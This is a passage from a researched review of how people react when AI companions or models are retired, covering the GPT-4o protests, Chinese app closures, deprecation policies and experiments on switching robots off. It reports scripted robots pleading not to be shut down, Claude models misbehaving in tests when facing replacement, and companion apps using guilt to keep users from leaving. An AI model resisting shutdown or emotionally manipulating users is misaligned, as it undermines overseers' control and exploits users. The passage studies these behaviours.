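The others are harder to classify. Chen joined a "rights-protection group", and Tang joined users who protested on the social media app Xiaohongshu, but the article doesn't say whom either group held responsible. Tang had been "very worried and scared" when she heard about the rules in May, though she assumed that Doubao's agents would survive. Wang talks only about missing her agent.

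Sixth Tone quotes none of the four criticising the government. In China, criticising a company is less risky than criticising a central government policy, and Sixth Tone belongs to a state-owned media group. The interviewees may have kept such views to themselves, or the editors may have left them out. Or the interviewees may sincerely have blamed the company, which sent the notice and chose the terms. Four press interviews aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and Sixth Tone presumably chose people with a story to tell. The article does openly connect the grief with the policy, and it quotes Chen Yu, a researcher at Fudan University, who calls for better regulation of platforms instead of outright bans.

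In a larger study, *After the lights go out*, Ling and Zou (2026) collected 5,372 public posts about the Doubao closure from the social network Weibo. They followed 114 accounts that posted both between the announcement and the closure (4 to 14 July) and in the twelve days from 15 July.

| What the post discussed | Before the closure (1,719 posts) | From the closure on (1,779 posts) |
|---|---|---|
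| Keeping or restoring the service, including protest | 43% | 44% |
| Saving records | 20% | 16% |
| Moving a character elsewhere | 13% | 11% |
| Rebuilding a character | 4% | 3% |
| Using another AI service as a substitute | 2% | 1% |

A post could fall into several categories or none. Users evidently could object to the closure in public, and often did. But Ling and Zou did not record whether the objections were about ByteDance, the regulators or the short notice. Posts that attacked the state may also have disappeared from Weibo before anyone could collect them.

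Accounts that posted more about companionship, shared history or farewell before the closure later posted more about saving records and rebuilding characters. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such posts, the odds that a later post was about rebuilding were 51% higher, and the odds that it was about saving records were 15% higher, after adjusting for how much the account had already written about each topic. The link with moving a character disappeared after the same adjustment.

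This fits Banks's idea that what people think they are losing affects what they try to keep. However, the 114 accounts were unusually active, some posts were reposts or news, and the researchers' search terms included the words for saving and moving. The percentages therefore describe these posts and not Chinese users in general.

### Whether warning and practical help make an ending easier

A study by Do and colleagues covers 30 disruptions of AI companions between February 2023 and May 2026, before the Chinese closures. Companies gave adequate notice in 10 cases and practical help in 8. Soulmate's users got a week's notice but no help, whereas users of the chatbot Pi could export their conversations. The maker of Moxie, a robot for children, released software intended to keep the robot's basic functions working after the company closed.

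For 19 of these events, the researchers analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments. They compared the language in the 90 days before each event with the two weeks after it, using forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as comparisons to account for unrelated changes. After an average event, the odds that a post showed signs of anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it contained suicidal language rose by 11.5%. If 2% of posts had contained suicidal language, an 11.5% increase in the odds would raise that share to about 2.2%. The evidence for this increase was weaker than for anxiety because the range of plausible values included no change.

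Suicidal language rose more when a company removed or severely restricted something that users relied on for the relationship. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no practical help. Adequate notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction. However, Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which a warning reduced feelings of loss, especially among strongly attached users. The two results may be compatible, because people can start grieving when a closure is announced, and the Reddit analysis used only one date for each event.

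The software could also have misread some posts. It was trained to recognise suicidal language using posts from a forum for people at risk, and users who write that a company has killed their companion may use some of the same words. Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, found a related weakness across 14 studies of altered or lost companions, where reports of severe distress came largely from what users said about themselves online rather than from clinical assessments.

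Poonsiriwong and colleagues would go further than notice and exports. They propose designing companions from the start to have an ending, with a farewell that makes clear the relationship is over and directs the user towards other people. In one of their designs, the companion suggests stopping. They haven't tested this, and users could easily feel rejected, as they did when Replika's companions began to change the subject.

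A user may also say farewell without feeling that the ending is final. Li knew which day would be her last with Scaramouche, and they spent it recalling how they had watched fireworks and cooked together. She told him, "No matter what, I will find you again."

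## The protest against the retirement of GPT-4o

Some users began protesting when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 and were still campaigning in October 2026. Press reports emphasised their grief, but in their posts they also often expressed distrust of OpenAI and appealed to users' rights.

### Two withdrawals

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by Wu's count. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the GPT-5 launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o and in a Reddit question session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Within days, paying subscribers could select GPT-4o again. Altman said OpenAI would watch how much people used it before deciding how long to keep it, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026),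 an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

Tension continued after the truce, with the dispute over routing in September. In November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote on X that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned", meaning that its behavior did not meet its makers' standards, and added, "I hope it dies soon." The post was later deleted.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. Business and education customers could use the model in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

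A petition to keep GPT-4o, which users started in April 2025, passed 20,000 signatures after the announcement and had 23,930 by October 2026. On 28 February, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with hundreds of paper cranes and messages about how the model had helped them. According to 量子位, the campaign's demands shrank. Users first asked OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back, then to stop substituting other models for it, then to publish its weights, and finally to at least promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded.

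Developers could still pay to use some versions of GPT-4o in their own software, but OpenAI withdrew the latest one used in ChatGPT from its developer service on 17 February. The newest fixed version left there dates from November 2024, so a user who went to the service to find a lost companion got an older GPT-4o.

### Grief and lost choice in the first nine days

Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* examines the first withdrawal using 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts made on X with the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and labelled it with whichever of ten codes applied.

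About 27% of the posts showed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% showed what Lai calls "instrumental dependency", and 6% showed both. One person wrote to a GPT-4o companion named Hugh and regretted not getting "a chance to say goodbye". Another wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A creative professional called GPT-4o a business partner and said its sudden removal was a huge blow to the business.

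Lai describes instrumental dependency as reliance on GPT-4o for work, but only 55 posts (3.7%) were coded for productivity. Most of the 13% classed as instrumental dependency were coded for "personal relevance", which covers feeling respected, validated and understood. These feelings are closer to attachment than to reliance for work. In a third of all posts, users treated GPT-4o as more than a tool, so the 27% figure may understate how many used the language of a relationship.

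Lai then suggests that private disappointment became a public protest because users had lost their choice of model. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote, and called this a basic right. To test this explanation, Lai used software to search the posts for phrases that expressed a loss of choice, such as "no option" or "forced", and phrases that claimed rights, such as "consent" or "user control".

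Rights language was nearly twice as common in posts that mentioned a loss of choice (27.7%) as in the others (14.9%). The risk ratio was 1.85, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 2.68, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation if the posts are independent of each other.

Of the 31 posts that used the strongest language about the loss of choice, such as "forced" or "dictated", 16 (51.6%) also claimed rights. With so few posts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of all the posts, so a few people could have written many of the 16. The share also did not rise gradually as the language grew stronger. Among the 41 posts that stated the loss of choice plainly but less forcefully, 14.6% claimed rights, no more than among posts that hardly mentioned it or did not mention it. Lai also treats the result as suggestive.

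The word lists are another problem. Lai says they do not overlap, but "removed without consent" is an example of strong language and "consent" is an example of rights language, so a single phrase could put a post in both groups. The software also found only about 10% of the posts in which the two researchers had seen a loss of choice, which left most of those posts in the comparison group. The researchers had labelled all 1,482 posts for both lost choice and rights, so a comparison based on their labels would have been more convincing.

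Lai concludes that talk of lost choice was associated with claims to rights but not with grief. Language about grief, friendship or betrayal was somewhat more common in posts about lost choice than in other posts (19.3% against 13.4%), but the difference could be due to chance. The confidence intervals for the rights and grief ratios overlap considerably, so the data do not show that lost choice is more closely tied to rights than to grief.

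The researchers' own reading of the posts is more informative than the word search. Lai's figures for how well the software matched the researchers' labels imply that they saw some loss of choice in about 45% of the posts, compared with the 27% that showed attachment. Many people evidently objected to how OpenAI removed GPT-4o, whether or not they were mourning it.

### Distrust and appeals to rights

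Wu's collection of 61,846 posts covers a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 38 languages. A language model, GPT-4o mini, labelled the posts using written definitions and marked 57,419 of them as clear enough to classify.

Each post was assigned one main theme. The most common was OpenAI's response to the controversy and whether users could trust the company (15.3%), followed closely by personal experiences with GPT-4o (14.9%). Another 9.7% were mainly about users' rights and how companies should govern AI. Almost 23% fitted none of the eight themes.

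The model also recorded why people wanted to keep GPT-4o and what they demanded. It found at least one reason in 22,879 posts and at least one demand in 27,560.

| What the post contained | Share of posts with a reason or demand |
|---|---|
| Reason: trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Reason: GPT-4o's way of talking | 31% |
| Reason: users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
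| Reason: no adequate replacement | 28% |
| Reason: public benefit or ethical principle | 25% |
| Reason: practical help or a history of working together | 11% |
| Demand: that OpenAI explain itself and take responsibility | 46% |
| Demand: access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Demand: an end to routing, restrictions and similar interventions | 21% |
| Demand: control over the choice of model | 20% |
| Demand: an end to the stigma against users | 13% |
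| Demand: respect for the rights or welfare of people or AI | 12% |
| Demand: fair notice or a proper replacement | 12% |
| Demand: long-term preservation or independent use | 4% |

Relationships were the most common reason people gave, but they did not dominate. Counting each post once, 54% of posts that gave a reason mentioned a relationship or GPT-4o's way of talking, while 46% mentioned rights, fairness or a wider public value. Among posts that asked for access to GPT-4o, appeals to relationships and to users' rights were equally common, at 24.7% each. More posts demanded accountability from OpenAI than demanded access to the model. Posts counted as demanding accountability if they asked for something such as disclosure, an explanation or an answer to users' concerns, but not if they only complained about the company in general.

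These percentages are approximate. Wu has so far tested the labelling of reasons, but not of themes or demands, by comparing the majority verdict of five language models with one person's independent labels on 200 posts. Agreement on the six main reasons was moderate to good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 to 0.80 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). But a majority of five models may be more accurate than GPT-4o mini alone. The gap between 15.3% and 14.9% is too small to be meaningful, but it would take a great deal of mislabelling to make the complaints about trust and rights disappear.

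The table also can't show how many protesters thought GPT-4o had a mind, because Wu put users' rights, respect for human–AI relationships and AI welfare into one category. Someone who wanted OpenAI to recognise their friendship with GPT-4o is in the same row as someone who thought the model could be wronged.

### What a hashtag can tell about other users

People who post with the #keep4o hashtag mostly want to keep GPT-4o. Users who preferred GPT-5, didn't notice the change or complained only briefly had little reason to use it. So even if both studies had labelled every post perfectly, we couldn't use them to estimate what share of ChatGPT's users grieved, felt cheated or cared at all.

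The percentages are also shares of posts, not of people. In Lai's sample, 208 accounts posted once while one posted 79 times. Lai's 27% could therefore be higher or lower than the share of accounts that expressed attachment.

The selection of posts also affects what people seem to want. Only 2.3% of Wu's posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Lai also found few accounts of people moving to other services, and thinks the protesters saw their companions as part of OpenAI's platform. Some clearly did, but people who had happily recreated a companion on another service would probably have discussed it under a different hashtag or none.

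The two studies do not independently confirm each other. Wu's period includes all of Lai's, so many of Lai's original posts are probably in both collections.

A hashtag sample is good evidence that certain views exist and that some people hold several at once. It is enough to refute the idea that the protesters were only grieving or only annoyed customers. Learning how common these views were overall would require surveying a random sample of users, including people who never post.

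### Whether attachment narrows the room for regulation

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) draws a political conclusion from 150 posts made on 8 and 9 August 2025, the first two days of the protest. Over 90% of the posts came from X. The search terms included "4o" and "gpt4o", so the search was not limited to the campaign's hashtag. Of the 74 Japanese posts, 58 (78%) expressed emotional attachment, compared with 29 of the 76 English posts (38%). The English posts more often contained insults, criticism of the company, or jokes and memes that fitted no category.

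Naito and a language model, GPT-5, labelled the 150 posts separately. They disagreed on 27, and Naito made the final decision. Posts with an ambiguous emotional tone, which were more common in Japanese, went into the more emotional category. This rule probably widened the gap between the languages, but it is unlikely to account for all of a 40-point difference. Naito also does not explain how the posts were chosen, and people who complain on X in Japanese may differ from those who do so in English in age, in how they used ChatGPT or in other ways. Naito attributes the difference to a Japanese view of the self as more dependent on others, but nobody measured this in the people who wrote the posts.

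Naito's larger claim is that attachment narrows the "governance window", the period in which companies and regulators can still change a model without too much resistance. The paper's subtitle refers to attachment's "impact on regulatory acceptance", but none of the six categories records whether a person supported regulation. Nobody asked these users about a law, a safety test or a regulator, and in August 2025 they were reacting to a company's product launch. A person can be furious that OpenAI removed a model overnight and still want the government to supervise OpenAI more closely.

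Some users did want official help. *Open Source GPT-4o*, a petition for the release of the model's weights, argues that GPT-4o served as assistive technology for neurodivergent people, such as those with autism, and urges supporters to file disability complaints with the US Department of Justice. The demands in Wu's data for explanations, fair notice and proper replacements would also restrict what OpenAI may do, and regulators could make any of them a rule.

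Naito's argument applies better to measures such as routing and restrictions. A fifth of the posts with demands opposed these or similar interventions, some of which OpenAI had introduced for safety. These users would probably resist a rule that required more such interventions. A backlash can also delay a model's withdrawal, as OpenAI's quick retreat in August 2025 shows, but OpenAI still retired GPT-4o six months later despite a renewed protest. Attachment may therefore make some interventions harder to carry out, but these posts can't show whether it reduces support for regulation in general.

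### The case for retirement, and the users' replies

OpenAI gave commercial and practical reasons for the retirement. It said it had brought GPT-4o back in 2025 because some subscribers needed more time to adapt and preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". According to the company, newer models had better personalities with adjustable warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It said retiring the model would let it concentrate on the models most people used.

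The campaigners disputed the 0.1% figure. In a petition from 2 February, they pointed out that ChatGPT had switched people to GPT-5 automatically for months, so they had to select GPT-4o by hand, and that free users could not select it at all. This is a good objection to using the figure to measure preference, because it counts people who could not choose GPT-4o as not choosing it. The figure may still measure use correctly, and use is what matters for the cost of running a model. Even 0.1% is a lot of people, 100,000 for every 100 million users.

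OpenAI's notice does not mention flattery or emotional reliance, though both are central to the argument that GPT-4o should be retired. OpenAI had already withdrawn the flattering update of April 2025. In August 2025 the company said that GPT-5 had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. Families began to sue OpenAI that month, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. If this is true, the people most attached to the model may be the ones it harms most, and their wish to keep it would be a poor reason to do so.

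OpenAI let business customers keep using GPT-4o for seven more weeks and developers for almost another year. This fits a decision based on cost and demand better than one based on safety, unless the company thought the danger came mainly from long personal conversations in ChatGPT.

Another safety argument is that the protest itself is a warning sign. Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher who suggested that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. They describe the campaign as a grief reaction and "not a rational assessment of capability loss", although they tested the models' replies, not the protesters' reasoning. The effect is plausible, but not every objection is evidence of it, since people also protest when a company discontinues a good product. In more than a quarter of the posts Wu studied that gave a reason, users said that nothing adequately replaced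 GPT-4o, and a person can prefer its way of talking without being mistaken about what newer models can do.

Users resented this diagnosis. In 13% of the posts with demands, they objected to stigma, including being described as addicted or delusional. One supporter wrote on X that after 14 months of campaigning, their persistence was not stubbornness, delusion or illness. Others said GPT-4o comforted them during depression, and some autistic users said it helped them organise their thoughts and put them into words. These accounts are evidence of what users valued, but they can't show whether the model did more good than harm overall, because people it harmed are unlikely to campaign for its return.

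Campaigners also argue that OpenAI could avoid the cost of running GPT-4o by publishing the weights so that others could run it. One supporter compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe, and complained that OpenAI considered the model too outdated to offer but too valuable to give away. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the version from March 2025, which predates the update that made the model flattering. The coalition noted that OpenAI's safety report had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action.

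Those ratings do not address the complaint about emotional reliance. Publishing the weights would also be irreversible, since OpenAI could not recall them or make anyone who ran them route a distressed teenager to a safer model. The coalition's fallback request, a promise not to delete the weights, avoids this problem and would cost OpenAI little, but it would not give anyone their companion back. Open weights also seem to have much less support than keeping GPT-4o in ChatGPT, since the petition of 2 February had only 472 signatures by October.

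### What the companies changed

OpenAI changed its newer models more than its policy on old ones. It says feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it added controls for tone. ChatGPT users got 15 days' notice of the retirement in 2026, after having no transition period in 2025.

On its page for developers, OpenAI promises them more notice, at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster withdrawal. Some developers may also be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity. OpenAI gave three months' notice for the last fixed versions of GPT-4o, which will stop working on 14 January 2027, and does not explain why the six-month minimum did not apply.

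In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic went further, promising to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expressed, though it did not promise to act on them. Its reasons included users' attachment to models, research on old models, the possibility that models have interests that matter morally, and safety tests in which some Claude models had behaved badly when faced with replacement.

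Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full use of this process. The company retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. In its interview, the model expressed an interest in sharing its thoughts, so Anthropic gave it a blog. The Decoder was sceptical in *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. Anthropic acknowledges that the interview context can bias a model's answers. An interview and a blog may also encourage users to think of retirement as something that happens to a person, although Anthropic says it is uncertain whether its models have moral status.

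For an attached user, continued access matters far more than stored weights. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised Anthropic's commitments to preserve weights as going beyond those of other AI companies, but wanted practical ways for people to keep using old models. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with the number it runs, and it has not promised to treat other models as it treated Opus 3. Its developer page, *Model deprecations*, says the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model and hopes to make past models available again "at some point". The page lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as retired on 30 November 2026.

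OpenAI faced similar complaints that month when it set a date for retiring GPT-5.6. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users called the news "painful" and said the replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior. GPT-4o's supporters had called GPT-5.6's generation cold and soulless. Some users evidently become attached to whichever model they know, so GPT-4o's unusual warmth can't fully explain the protest against its retirement.

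## Experiments on blame, perceived minds and switching machines off

People who post that a company killed their chatbot may differ in many ways from people who post that the company discontinued a product. They may have used the chatbot more, been lonelier, or already believed that machines can feel. Posts therefore can't show whether thinking of a chatbot as a person changes whom people blame or how they treat it. Experiments can come closer because researchers randomly assign the description or machine each person gets. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar on average in everything else, so a difference in their answers probably comes from what the researchers varied.

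These experiments are limited because researchers can only vary what they can build or describe. Participants have usually spent a few minutes with a robot or read a paragraph about an imaginary AI.

### Robots that ask to stay on

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play the puzzle game Mastermind with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. After eight minutes, the experimenter told them by walkie-talkie to switch it off, which they had read would erase its memory and personality forever. The robot, which the experimenter controlled from another room, immediately began to plead, with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" As participants turned a dial to switch it off, its speech slowed down, like that of the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

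All 38 people in the final analysis switched off the robot, iCat. The researchers had varied whether it gave good advice during the game and whether it was agreeable. People took 34.5 seconds on average to switch it off when both were true and 11.8 seconds when neither was.

The researchers conclude that intelligent, agreeable robots seem more alive. But they used hesitation as their measure of how alive a robot seemed, and did not ask people about this in their questionnaire. Only eight people met the intelligent, agreeable robot, and their hesitation times varied widely. Timing started with the experimenter's instruction, so it included time that people spent listening. Because every robot pleaded, the experiment can't show what difference the plea made.

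The paper gives no reasons for the hesitation. In WGBH's *No Mercy for Robots* (2013), Bartneck recalls people arguing with the robot, saying things like "No! I really have to do it now, I'm sorry!"

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested the effect of a robot pleading not to be switched off. They analysed data from 85 people, nearly all students, who each spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao. Each participant planned a week with Nao and went through questions with it, such as whether the participant preferred pizza or pasta. A voice over a loudspeaker then said, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." For a random half of the participants, the researchers had Nao respond, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and add that it was scared it would stay dark.

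Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 (30%) left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. The difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few people, the true share among those who hear the plea could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 45%.

Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people who left Nao on why they had done so, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two were curious whether it would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. Most of these people evidently responded to the fear or the wish that the robot had expressed. They may have believed that it had these feelings, or gone along with it as they would with a character in a story.

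The researchers had also expected people to be more reluctant to switch Nao off after a friendly conversation, in which it told jokes and talked about itself, than after an impersonal one, in which it only recorded answers. The friendly version did not significantly change how many people left it on. Among those who switched off a pleading robot, people who had met the impersonal version took longer, 14.4 seconds against 6.2. The researchers suggest that a sudden outburst from a businesslike machine confused them. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result. The times also leave out everyone who refused to switch the robot off, so the comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups.

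Bartneck's participants hesitated longer before switching off a more agreeable robot, but Horstmann's hesitated less with a friendlier one. It is therefore doubtful that a likeable manner makes people reluctant, and the robot's plea is the better-supported cause.

### A second plea, and a robot arm that collapses

Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, used the same type of robot with 106 students in Hungary. This time the experimenter told everyone at the start to switch it off when they had finished. When they reached for the button, Nao said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." The researchers counted 35 people (33%) as leaving it on.

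That is close to Horstmann's 30%, even though refusing here meant ignoring a direct instruction. But the 35 include anyone who told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do, so some were checking rather than refusing. The experimenter assured those who were unsure that switching Nao off would not harm it. Six participants worried about their own lack of skill, including one who was "afraid of ruining it". Every participant heard the plea, so unlike Horstmann's study, this one has no comparison to show whether the plea caused the reluctance.

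Őrsi and colleagues randomly varied the person's role. Some worked with Nao as an equal, some supervised it, and some only talked to it. The researchers expected equals to give in more often, but 34% of equals, 28% of supervisors and 36% of those who only talked to it gave in, and these differences are well within chance. But supervisors decided faster when they switched it off and more slowly when they left it on.

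The results on people's attitudes conflict. In a simple comparison, people who switched Nao off and people who left it on did not differ significantly in their negative attitudes towards robots. In a statistical model that also included tension and comfort, each extra point of negative attitude was associated with 67% higher odds of switching it off. The researchers had tried several models before choosing this one, and the first and largest did not fit the data significantly. People who felt more tension, meaning they found the plea more upsetting, were more likely to leave the robot on. Őrsi and colleagues suggest that these people may have been too shocked to act or may have obeyed the robot, but acknowledge that their experiment can't show which.

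People can feel this reluctance and still treat a robot differently from a person. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bartneck and others that copied Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, with a robot in place of the human victim. The participants were uncomfortable and showed compassion, but all of them gave the robot the maximum electric shock, compared with 40% in the corresponding study with a human.

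Switching off a machine can make people talk about death even when the machine hasn't asked for anything. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes beside an industrial robot arm that moved as if it were following their work. The experimenter then asked them to switch it off to prevent overheating. For half the students, the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed, while for the rest it slowly folded up before the power went off.

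| What the robot arm did | Negative terms, such as "dying" | Neutral terms, such as "going to sleep" |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed at once | 17 of 20 people | 3 of 20 people |
| Folded up slowly | 3 of 20 people | 17 of 20 people |

Both groups had pressed the same switch on the same machine, so the difference in language came from how the arm moved as it shut down. Afterwards, people rated the arm that had folded up as more lifelike, by 0.78 standard deviations, and more intelligent, by 0.81, so talk of death was more common about the arm they rated as less lifelike. The ratings came after the shutdown, and a collapsed robot may just look less lively. Still, the result is a reason not to treat "it died" as a measure of belief in a mind, since the phrase may partly describe how suddenly something stopped.

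### Chatbots that plead when the user leaves

A chatbot has no body and usually no switch that the user controls, but it can try to keep the user from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 1,200 farewells to six popular companion apps, using a language model to write the user's side of each conversation. The apps answered 37% of the farewells with one of six tactics to delay the user, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or a promise of something interesting. Five of the six apps did this, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

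The researchers tested the tactics in experiments with a total of 3,300 American adults. After saying goodbye, people who received a reply that used one of them engaged with the chatbot up to 14 times as much as those who received an ordinary reply. This multiple can be large even if people stay only briefly, because someone who gets an ordinary goodbye has little reason to write more.

People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger at the pressure, not enjoyment. Some felt guilty or "creeped out". The tactics also made people more inclined to give up the app and speak badly of it, especially when the chatbot's language was needy or coercive. These varied motives are another reason to interpret the robot experiments cautiously, since someone who hesitates for ten seconds could be feeling pity, curiosity or irritation.

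People sometimes refuse to harm an AI even when they don't believe it can feel. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Allen and Caviola in which people could earn more money by harming an AI in each of three rounds. On average, they harmed it in about 1.8 rounds and gave up the extra money in the others, although they did not perceive the AI as able to feel. Many explained that harming it was "just wrong", reflected bad character or showed a broader tendency to harm others. Users who protest that a company has been cruel to a chatbot could be making a similar judgment about the company's character.

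### Measuring intention, feeling and control separately

Asking only whether a chatbot "has a mind" would mix several beliefs, so researchers ask about each one separately. The first four rows below paraphrase questions from *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), which people answered on scales from 0 to 100. The last row comes from Joo's experiments on blame.

| What the question is about | What researchers ask |
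|---|---|
| Planning and self-control | To what extent can it make plans, work towards goals and control itself? |
| Capacity to feel | To what extent can it experience pain and pleasure? |
| Moral responsibility | To what extent does it deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome? |
| Moral concern | How wrong would it be to harm it? |
| Intention | To what extent can it make intentional decisions? |

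Somebody who wants a chatbot treated gently may not hold it responsible for anything. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) varied descriptions of an AI's autonomy and sentience separately, then measured how much mind, autonomy and sentience people saw in it. It used separate scales for how people should treat AI, how threatened they felt, and whether they supported bans on advanced AI.

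However, researchers often average the questions back together. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* combines planning and self-control into one score for agency. Joo combines intentional decisions with planning and awareness, and treats having a personality as part of the capacity to feel, although a user can easily find a chatbot's personality charming without thinking it feels anything. Both scales also measure the AI's own abilities, but blame depends at least as much on whether the company had enough control over the AI to prevent the harm.

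### Whether a human-like AI takes blame from its maker

According to the review in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, people in earlier experiments blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for failing at a task. They also gave more blame or credit to a robot that acted autonomously, even when its autonomy had not directly contributed to the result.

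Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked whether this extra blame reduces the blame placed on the people behind the machine. In the first of three studies, a survey without random assignment, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo service labelling Black people as gorillas, and divided 100% of the responsibility among four parties. The AI received only 7.8% on average. For each extra point of mind they perceived in the AI on a seven-point scale, people assigned it 3.8 percentage points more responsibility and the company about 3 percentage points less.

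The other two studies were experiments. In one, 163 people read about an AI that gave important people priority for Covid vaccines or censored important news. Half read about a plain program, and the other half read about an AI with a name and a private life. In the vaccine story, this AI was "Tay", a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and liked *Star Wars*. In the last study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. It was described either as "the AI" and "the algorithm" or as "Tony", a guitar player who could "make intentional decisions".

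| Party | Fault from 1 to 7: human-like AI | Fault from 1 to 7: plain AI | Share of blame: human-like AI | Share of blame: plain AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.0 | 2.4 | 10% | 6% |
| Programmer | 6.1 | 5.8 | 25% | 23% |
| Company | 6.0 | 5.6 | 23% | 29% |
| Government | 5.2 | 5.0 | 11% | 11% |
| AI management team | not included | not included | 30% | 31% |

The human-like description made people blame the AI somewhat more in both experiments, by about a third of a standard deviation. When people rated each party's fault freely, the company's rating also rose slightly, though not by enough to rule out chance. But when they had to divide 100% of the blame among the parties, the company's share fell by about six points. Part of that drop comes from the format, because giving the AI more of a fixed total means giving someone else less.

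The evidence for the fall is also weak. Joo used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, and got p = 0.045. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Joo had not predicted which party would benefit, and advises caution because the result depended on how people assigned blame.

The total amount of blame people assign doesn't seem to be fixed. Joo cites research in which people blamed manufacturers or governments more for accidents when self-driving cars were more autonomous. But people may shift blame when their own conduct is in question. Joo also cites an experiment by Dong and Bocian in which people who made decisions together with an AI tended to take responsibility for good outcomes and assign it to the AI for bad ones.

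None of this tests the corrupted-innocence explanation of the original Tay. News stories that portrayed Tay as a child led astray may have moved blame from Microsoft to Twitter users, but Joo's stories had no trolls, and participants had no option to blame users. The experiment about Tony and the violent videos does show how little most people blame the AI itself. Even Tony received only a tenth of the responsibility, less than half as much as the company.

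### Whether plainer language or an explanation changes blame

In an experiment by Hou and colleagues, the wording of the articles made little or no difference. The experiment came close to testing whether removing human-like descriptions of an AI would reduce any blame they add. Its questions about safety testing were its closest measure of support for rules.

The two results can be reconciled because Joo's treatment was stronger than Hou's. Hou's articles differed by a few phrases, such as whether a model "thinks". Joo's human-like AI had a name, hobbies and, in Tony's case, the stated ability to make intentional decisions, which gives readers who believe it a reason to blame the AI more. Even this treatment raised the average rating of the AI's mind only from 2.1 to 3.0 out of 7. Replacing "thinks" with "calculates" in an article is therefore unlikely to change much about whom readers blame.

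Readers of Joo's plain version had never been introduced to Tony, so it also did not correct an earlier impression. People who already think of a chatbot as a person may not change their minds when someone describes it as an algorithm, and may feel insulted. The GPT-4o campaigners resented being told they were deluded.

Őrsi and colleagues expect that people who know more about how a robot works will be less likely to credit it with conscious intentions, but they present this as a hypothesis for later research. Yun and colleagues showed every participant their companion's hidden instructions, so the study had no comparison group.

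Researchers could test the effect of a correction by giving all participants the story of Lee Luda, telling a random half that the bot had not learned from its users' messages, and asking everyone how much they blame the trolls and Scatter Lab, the company. The correction might lead people to blame the company more. It could also leave the trolls' share of the blame unchanged, since people may condemn someone for trying to corrupt a chatbot even if the attempt could not have worked.

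### When one failure counts against other systems

People may also judge unrelated AIs by one AI's failure. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on failures in public services, including the allocation of benefits and law enforcement. People generalised more from an AI's failure than from a human's. The researchers registered their plans in advance and found the pattern across several policy areas, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference could still be small.

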